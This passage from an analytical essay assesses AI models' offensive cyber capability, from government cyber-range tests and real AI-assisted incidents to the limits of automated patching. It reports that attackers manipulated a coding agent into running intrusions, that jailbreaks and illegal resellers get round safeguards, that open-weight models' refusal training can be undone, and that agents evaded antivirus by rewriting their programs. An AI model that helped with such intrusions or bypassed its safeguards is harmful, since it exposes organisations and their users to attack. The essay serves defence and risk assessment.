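Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, so these figures are not estimates of Mythos Preview's actual reliability. But they show why long chains can protect a network well for years and then quite suddenly stop, because a chain's length helps the defender only while the attacker fails often enough at each step.

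A run that stops early can also do harm. Marlow's intruder took a tenth of the customer accounts without completing the attack.

AISI's other early range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates an attack on a site with industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck on the site's ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

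Both ranges were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, no security staff opposed it, and AISI did not penalise it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test dealt with some of these weaknesses. *Zero Energy* is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

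AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

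These estimated costs cover only model usage, not the people who set up the test or the software that connects the model to the network. Even so, $168 is only about 0.3% of the $50,000 that the target was worth in the earlier toy model.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of it succeeding in all twelve runs would be less than one in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

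GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, even though it scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and averaged 94% on simulated network attacks in a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success on short tasks is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can complete a long attack, and two models that perform similarly on short tasks can differ greatly on a long attack.

Constantin reports that besides applying known tools, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. A defence that relies on attackers using familiar tools would be weaker against models like these.

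### What made the test easier

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the model: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

The fourth premise is that AI lowers the cost of finding and joining flaws. The test showed that the cost is low for somebody who has the model without safeguards, but most criminals don't have that version. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

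Safeguards can make a big difference. When Wang and colleagues turned on the standard filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. But the researchers used ordinary instructions and didn't try to trick the filters. OpenAI reports that in tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

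If one request in twelve gets through, an attacker can keep asking. But OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky, so each attempt may also bring the attacker closer to losing access. This makes the safeguards a layer with detection, like the earlier example in which being caught mattered more than the number of attempts. That detection is absent when an attacker privately runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

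The third premise is that the cost of finding and joining flaws has kept attackers away. At a well-monitored company, though, the risk of being caught may have deterred them more. Zero Energy involved no security team and didn't measure that risk, so it can't show how the models would do where getting caught ends the attack.

The running times suggest how quickly a security team would need to respond. Marlow's technician read the alarm six hours after it sounded. If it had sounded at the start of an attack as fast as the quickest Zero Energy run, the intruder would have finished before the technician read it. An attack of median length would have had more than nine hours left to run. Good monitoring could therefore have stopped many of these attacks if the alarm had gone off early and somebody had responded the same day.

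Under the second premise, an attacker has to get through several layers. The set-up error may have let the model skip part of that work, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against a network without the error.

The error also supports the premise that every layer has flaws. Specialists spent five months on this network, trying to make it hard to attack, and still made a mistake that helped the attacker. Most companies have less time and expertise, and must keep their networks running while they change them.

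The result still matters. AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. By December, two models had repeatedly broken into a network with good controls and no planted weakness. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

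### Alarms, decoys and larger networks

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack in its tests, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If models keep getting better at attacking but hardly any better at avoiding detection, alarms will stay more useful than layers that only slow an attacker down.

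Irregular also reports that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, writes that experts found Astra could use previously unknown flaws to execute code in "hardened browsers". These findings may not conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. A company that calls its network hardened therefore can't assume the network resembles the targets that withstood Astra.

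The most detailed public evidence on noisy attackers comes from *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an openly available set of eight simulated company networks. Of the 156 machines in these networks, 113 were decoys that played no part in the intended attack. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had an AI agent defending them that reacted to suspicious activity.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding tool, solved 31.7% of the network tasks on average. When Liu and colleagues told it which weaknesses to look for, it solved 46.3%. It solved 16.1% of the tasks that required breaking into web applications, or 33.0% with hints. The other five systems did worse on both kinds of task.

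Liu and colleagues traced many failures to poor judgement. The agents wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit. In one case, they took over an internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have led them further. They were good at single steps but weak at seeing how one step could help with the next, which an attack chain requires.

The agents were also noisy, repeatedly touching *honeypots* (fake services set up only to attract intruders) and leaving warnings in the logs. Antivirus software was less of an obstacle, because when it removed an agent's program, the agent could often change the program and carry on. A layer that recognises suspicious behaviour might therefore have hindered these agents more than one that recognises known malicious files.

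These scores are much lower than those on Zero Energy, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues tested older models and stopped each task after two hours, while even the fastest Zero Energy run took more than four. AgentCyberRange also had decoys and simulated defenders, so its lower scores may partly reflect better defences. Measuring their effect would require running the same model on the same network with and without these defences.

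*RangeFactory* (2026) ran a controlled test of network size by placing each of 287 attack chains in four networks, which ranged from about 7 visible machines to about 50. The models had an hour and 300 turns for each run. Their success rate was only about 10 percentage points lower in the largest network than in the smallest, though the models spent much more effort exploring irrelevant machines.

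The extra machines in this test used up the attacker's time but didn't block any route, so their effect would probably shrink if the models had more time.

### Growth, and the effect of a larger budget

AISI estimates how quickly models are improving from a separate set of short hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

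In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

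The estimate up to February is fairly stable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR, a research non-profit, had found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. The tasks also stand alone, so the trend may not apply to attacks on whole networks.

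On these tasks, AISI allows the models only 2.5 million *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It sets this limit because without one, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. On The Last Ones, it allowed up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more.

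Extra time helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours for each ExploitGym task. Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first half hour and stopped at roughly 15 exploits. Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Making attacks expensive may protect a system less as models become more capable. A model that isn't good enough to get past a layer will fail however much the attacker spends. A more capable model sometimes fails only because its budget runs out, and an attacker with a valuable target can pay for a longer run. Published success rates for the best models are therefore closer to a minimum than to an upper limit, at least for attacks that nobody interrupts.

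Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even with the small budget. The Zero Energy range was meant to be hard enough, but Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote after the results that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

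## What attackers have done with AI so far

Models can now break into simulated company networks on their own. Real attackers may not get the same results, because they face obstacles that the tests left out, such as security teams and the risk of arrest. Public evidence of real attackers using AI comes mainly from a few incidents since November 2025. Attackers clearly used AI in most of these incidents, but how much it helped them is much less clear.

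### The campaign against thirty targets

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the group manipulated the agent into carrying out the attacks. The agent ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and it needed people only at a few key moments.

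Anthropic can describe this division of labour because the attackers were using its own product, but it can see less of what happened inside the targets' networks. The review describes attempts to break in but doesn't list which layers failed where. The stolen credentials and exploited flaws suggest weak login checks and vulnerable software. Another layer, the safeguards that should have stopped Claude Code from helping, certainly failed.

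The campaign used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, about as many as attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium risk, but Anthropic's scoring system gave it the maximum score of 100. Security teams often judge attackers by how many techniques they use, and by that measure the campaign was unremarkable. Anthropic thinks the danger came from an agent that could link the steps and decide what to do next, an ability the catalogue doesn't list.

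Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for the harder task of moving through a network after getting in. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

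Skill also made little difference to how many techniques these attackers used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. This evidence from real attackers gives some support to the fourth premise, that AI lowers the cost of finding and joining flaws, because attackers would otherwise have to pay for skill they lack.

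### The first exploit that Google credited to AI

In May 2026 Google announced that, for the first time, it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

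In this case, people planned the campaign and AI apparently did some or all of the work on the exploit, though Google stated the AI's part only as a belief. An exploit works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so an investigator who has only the finished code must infer how the attacker made it. Anthropic didn't have to rely on that kind of inference in the Claude Code case.

Google's announcement doesn't report any victim whose layers of defence failed. The case matters because patching quickly can't stop a zero-day, so the targets would have had to rely on their other layers.

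### From patch to attack without a person

As recently as September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. It described one in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November. The system was a framework (software that coordinates several AI agents) that worked backwards from newly released patches to the flaws they fixed, then wrote exploits and launched them without human approval.

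Google's analysts believe that an attack by Russian-speaking hackers was the first in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). People still had to set up the AI framework used in the attack. Its settings include a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat" (SiliconANGLE, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

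The researchers know about the framework because its operators left a server exposed. The server held scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors, along with victim data that mostly pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or state, because comments in Russian are not enough to identify who was responsible.

Patching was the layer most likely to have failed at these websites, because the framework targeted flaws that already had a fix. One script removed rival attackers' back doors, so the operators expected that others had already broken into some of the sites, perhaps without any AI. Automation may have let the operators reach a larger number of poorly maintained sites, but there is no sign that it got them into well-maintained ones.

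Google also described attackers who used publicly available frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion. One attacked an American aerospace organisation, and another scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities between late August and early October. These frameworks leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. AI agents also left many traces in the AgentCyberRange tests.

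Attacks on print servers affected more organisations. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in the servers' management software and used them as zero-days. A second campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. SiliconANGLE reports that the attackers in this second campaign are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, found that one foothold led to control of the network's administrator account within minutes. An alarm that nobody reads for six hours, like Marlow's, would have made no difference against an attack that fast.

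AI also produces a lot of attack code that doesn't work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two vulnerabilities. Within days, people had published hundreds of supposed exploits for them. Google judged that most of these exploits did nothing and that AI had probably written them. Attackers who want to use them have to find the few that work, much as software maintainers have to sort through false bug reports.

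### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on its internal systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted staff systems, including those for payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, called the cyberattack on the Commission's internal systems an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He told journalists that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name the tool or the attackers, or estimate the scale of the attack, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that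 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, identified the tool, citing an official who spoke to Politico.

Knowing which tool the attackers used is not enough to determine how much of the attack it carried out. It could have run the whole attack or only found one weakness that a person then exploited. The Commission has not explained how the attackers got in, so we also don't know which layers of defence failed first.

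The later layers worked better. Somebody noticed the attack, and Regnier said many elements of it had been contained. The Commission also took several services offline as a precaution, which probably caused some of the disruption to payroll and leave requests. Marlow's technician made a similar choice when disconnecting the portal.

On 19 November Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. Five days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, the Commission's training website. The two statements are compatible, but the first was incomplete, and later findings may change the account again.

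### No rise, then a marked rise

If AI makes attacks much cheaper, they should eventually become more common. In September 2026 there was little sign of this. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported that experts had still not seen such a rise when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on 3 November.

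The NCSC changed its assessment three weeks later. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) said the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold that they or their agents could use later.

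The rise apparently began around the time observers were reporting that there wasn't one. One possible reason is that an organisation has to notice an attack, investigate it and tell someone before it appears in official reports. The Commission took four days just to confirm the attack on itself.

The statements also measure different things. Those from September and early November compared patches with attacks of all kinds. The November post was about attacks that used AI, which can multiply without the total rising if existing attackers switch from manual work to agents. The NCSC gave no figures for the rise. Some of it may also come from better recognition, because investigators who know what a noisy framework looks like will find it in more cases.

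Google recorded an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month in 2026 before August, and 22 in August. If these cases occurred independently at a steady average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 400 months. They aren't fully independent, since attackers used the two print-server flaws together, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain the August figure. The count includes attacks made without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the increase, and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

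The NCSC had earlier predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The incidents of autumn 2026 fit that forecast well. The agency strengthened its language again on 1 December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this warning followed the Zero Energy results, so it reflects test results rather than a new wave of attacks.

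### Old weaknesses

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's November post: "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." The agents used ordinary tools that a typical attacker would already have had, and the agency said good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

One reassuring reading of this is that attackers are using AI to break into organisations that had left an easy way in, so those with sound layers of defence have little to fear yet. The public details of all the November cases are consistent with this. The French websites were probably missing patches, and nobody has shown that the Commission's attackers needed anything sophisticated.

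Another reading, based on the argument that AI makes mistakes easier to find, is that organisations have always neglected some of the basics, and most got away with it because finding their mistakes took more effort than it was worth. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, takes this view. He said in remarks for the launch of the annual report that the risk was rising because vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" could now be found and exploited on a vast scale. The November post gives the example of a forgotten key, a mistake of the same kind as Marlow's forgotten passage. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes.

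A calculation shows how both readings can be true. Suppose a firm has 200 settings that an outsider can test, and it gets each one wrong 1% of the time. A person who gets bored and stops after testing 20 has an 18% chance of finding at least one mistake. An agent that tests all 200 has an 87% chance. To bring the agent's chance down to 18%, the firm would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%.

The numbers are invented, but the NCSC does describe the frameworks as searching exhaustively. Good practice still works in this example, consistent with the first reading, but the firm needs ten times as much of it as before. Precautions that were adequate in 2024 could therefore be inadequate by 2026.

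Attackers' reliance on old weaknesses also doesn't show that AI can do nothing more, because an intruder has no reason to try a harder method when an easy one works. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, including those of the development platform Hugging Face. Although these models were among the most capable in the world, in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

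The first reading would be doubtful if attackers using AI regularly got through well-maintained layers. The best candidate so far is the zero-day exploit that Google found in May, but Google may have stopped that attack before it spread. If the second reading is right, attackers will increasingly target organisations that were not previously worth the effort. An education website in France and some of the hundreds of organisations with vulnerable print servers might be examples. But none of the reports compares the victims with those of earlier years, or shows what the attackers spent and earned.

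On the present evidence, the second reading explains more, because it accounts for both the old weaknesses and the timing. Neglect alone can't explain why attacks rose in autumn 2026, since the neglect predated the rise. This doesn't mean that layers are failing in general. The attacks have mostly removed protection that organisations had only because nobody had looked for the weaknesses.

### How much of the Binance theft was due to AI?

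In late October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. An AI tool was involved, but the details cast doubt on describing the theft as the costliest AI-assisted attack on record.

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June an employee on the team responsible for digital wallets downloaded a tampered program. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials. In September a second engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met virtually with the supposed chief executive, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four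 minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

This attack lasted more than four months and was mostly patient deception. The AI tool appears in one step near the end. Binance removed the attackers once, after the first infection, but they came back through a different employee. As in the toy model of detection, catching the attackers helped much less because they could return.

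The AI tool made the difference in the theft only if the attackers would have failed without it. They might have reached the developers' systems some other way, perhaps a week later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers like these succeed 50% of the time without AI and 60% with it. AI would then make the difference in only one of every six successful attacks, but it would appear in all six incident reports.

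Investigators can also miss attackers' use of AI. AI could, for example, have helped the attackers write convincing messages to the engineers without leaving a trace that an investigator would recognise, and Binance's account doesn't show whether it did.

The AI tool belonged to Binance, so the theft is weak evidence that AI reduces the effort attackers need to search for flaws. It is better evidence that a company's own AI tools can give an intruder another way to move between parts of the company's network.

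### Who can obtain these abilities

Not everyone has equal access to the models that did best in tests. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners kept it from most criminals but also from most defenders. Companies that release a model to the public add safeguards instead. Anthropic, for example, now uses safeguards on its most capable models to detect and block malware development and bulk data theft. Companies can also ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts in its review.

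Attackers can get around these restrictions. In the November 2025 campaign, they manipulated a public model. The NCSC reports that attackers now also buy access from illegal resellers, which presumably makes it harder for an AI company to know who is using its model and makes banning any one account less useful.

The agency also mentions "cheap, capable open models". Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Users can also often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google's researchers found that the framework on the exposed server used privately run models alongside leading commercial ones.

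Open-weight models have been less capable than the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, measured this lag on 70 short hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, including the 32-step attack The Last Ones. The table shows which earlier closed model each open-weight model resembled.

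| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full-length range attempt | About $46 | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The two estimates overlap, and the groups made them separately and months apart, so the difference is no reason to think the gap is growing again.

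The same range attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for that money. V4-Pro is weaker, but an attacker searching thousands of small firms for forgotten keys may not need a better model. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's testing of either model, and the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

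AISI based the range result on only a few simulated networks and regards it as weaker evidence than the short-task results. It also warned against assuming that open-weight models would match the latest advances on the same schedule, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved so suddenly. If the gap holds, an open-weight model will be able to solve a network like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. Any attacker could then run the attack without an AI company monitoring it.

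### What the public record leaves out

AI companies can see only their own users. Anthropic's 832 accounts belonged to attackers who chose Claude and were caught, and the review left out banned accounts with too little detail to assess. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer will never appear in such a review. As more attackers do this, AI companies could report less misuse while the real amount grows.

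Other investigators depend on attackers' mistakes. Google learned about the patch-to-exploit framework because the framework's operators left a server unprotected, and a more careful group might be running something similar undetected. Noisy frameworks are also easier to find, and the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier, in which case fewer attacks could be detected even as more succeed.

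Victims have reasons to stay silent, such as embarrassment and the fear of being sued. The Commission publicly confirmed on 19 November that it had been attacked, four weeks after detecting the attack and on the same day that Politico first reported it. A private company may say nothing if no journalist asks about it. Many victims also don't know whether AI was involved, because a login with a stolen password looks the same in the records whether a person or an AI agent typed the password.

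These gaps mostly hide attacks, so the true number of AI-assisted intrusions is probably higher than the public record suggests. But other pressures inflate AI's apparent role. A breached organisation may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI tool than an old password, and security companies sell more products when the threat sounds new. Journalists are also more likely to cover an attack that involved AI.

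Government agencies have a wider view than any single company. The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources (*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, 2026). That makes the "marked rise" it reports more credible than one company's count of banned accounts, but outsiders can't examine the classified intelligence or work out how large the rise was.

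## Whether automated repair can keep up

The argument's fifth premise is that defenders adjust more slowly than attacks become easier. AI now writes many patches, but people still have to check, release and install them, and those steps usually take much longer than finding the flaws.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose volunteers maintain the open-source library that reads scanned delivery notes for Marlow's portal, and a researcher using an AI model finds a flaw in it. The researcher confirms the flaw by building a test file that triggers it, then reports it privately to the volunteers. They write a patch, test it and release a new version. An engineer still has to install that version in Marlow's portal and check that the portal works with it.

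| Stage | What AI speeds up | What the stage still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading and testing code | Very little, if the searcher has the code |
| Confirmation | Building a test that triggers the flaw | People to judge flaws that no tool can detect |
| Private disclosure | Writing reports and spotting duplicates | A maintainer with time to read them |
| Patch | Writing the change | Review by someone who knows the program |
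| Release | Running tests | Other products that contain the same code |
| Installation | Listing the affected machines | Approval, a quiet hour for maintenance, old equipment |

According to Anthropic, researchers by convention publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it has become riskier because different people are finding the same flaws.

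AI has changed installation less than any other stage of repair. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) notes that most organisations were already unable to fix every flaw in their systems. Some still track flaws in spreadsheets and overlook whole machines. Hospitals and factories also own equipment they can't feasibly patch, so they have to protect it in other ways. For flaws that attackers are already using, deSouza recommends agreeing in advance on emergency steps, such as cutting a system off from the internet while engineers test the permanent fix.

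By a rough calculation, most of the delay in fixing a flaw comes after maintainers have produced a patch. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them in spring 2026. The median organisation in Verizon's study then took 43 days to install a patch, which brings the total to about 57 days. If AI cut the maintainers' time to a single day, the total would still be about 44 days.

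A company that runs software only on its own servers avoids most of this delay, because releasing the fix also installs it for every customer.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the 2016 contest that Mayhem won. This time the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Teams could earn up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed.

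Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the team that came second, explains that a "task" meant any successful submission, including proof of a flaw or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure overstates the cost of a patch because several teams often patched the same flaw.

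Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest afterwards and found that many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63, and a general coding agent could patch 33 when given a file that triggered each flaw. Team Atlanta's winning system scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because it kept running after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

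The contest used models from mid-2025, so current systems can probably do better. It also didn't test whether busy maintainers would accept the patches or whether hospitals would install them.

### How a patch passes its tests and is still wrong

Developers usually check automatically that a program with a security patch still builds, that the input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does, and that the existing tests still pass. A patch can pass all three checks and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of what the program should do.

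Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the planted flaws to two simple agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. People then reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

Suppose Marlow's image library crashes when a file's stated size is larger than its actual size. A patch might reject the one false size in the test file but accept other false sizes. It might stop the crash where it happens but leave other parts of the library using the false size. Or it might reject every large scan, which prevents the crash but also stops clerks from doing their work.

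The agents made mistakes of all these kinds. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, they often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a new memory fault.

Running both agents cost $341 in model usage. Reviewing their patches took two person-weeks, or about $8,000 at $100 an hour, so cheaper models would hardly change the total cost.

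The contest's own systems varied even more. About 84% of the winner's patches were correct, compared with 23% for the least accurate of the main competitors. The more accurate systems tried several triggering inputs against each patch, fuzzed the patched program, or asked a model to criticise the change. These checks help and require few resources, but they didn't eliminate wrong patches.

Google uses similar checks in CodeMender, a code-repair agent that its DeepMind laboratory announced in October 2025. Google said then that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that Google's researchers had reviewed every patch before sending it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) states that a person must approve each patch from Claude Security, the company's product for scanning and repairing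 code, before it is applied. This caution is sensible given the error rates above, but it limits repair to the speed at which people can review patches.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with the AI model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

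The project soon produced more reports than maintainers could handle. In about a month, Anthropic reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 75 of them by late May, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The average patch time of two weeks covers only those 75, so the average for all 530 will be longer. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic blaming the limited human capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

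*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws as of November. Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

That is a repair rate of less than 0.6%, but the real rate is almost certainly higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, which is more repairs than the whole record shows.

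Many findings may also never have reached a maintainer. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596. Maintainers had patched 97 of those, or 6%. That rate is still low, but much of the backlog was waiting for someone to check and report it.

People also disagree about how many of the findings matter. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, while VulnCheck notes that curl's maintainers judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities. Both figures could be right if many of the reports describe real bugs that don't threaten security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic has since published about a fifth of its findings, but outsiders still can't check the rest.

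The record does support the fifth premise for projects that depend on volunteers. For a well-staffed project like Firefox, it shows very little.

### Paying for fixes

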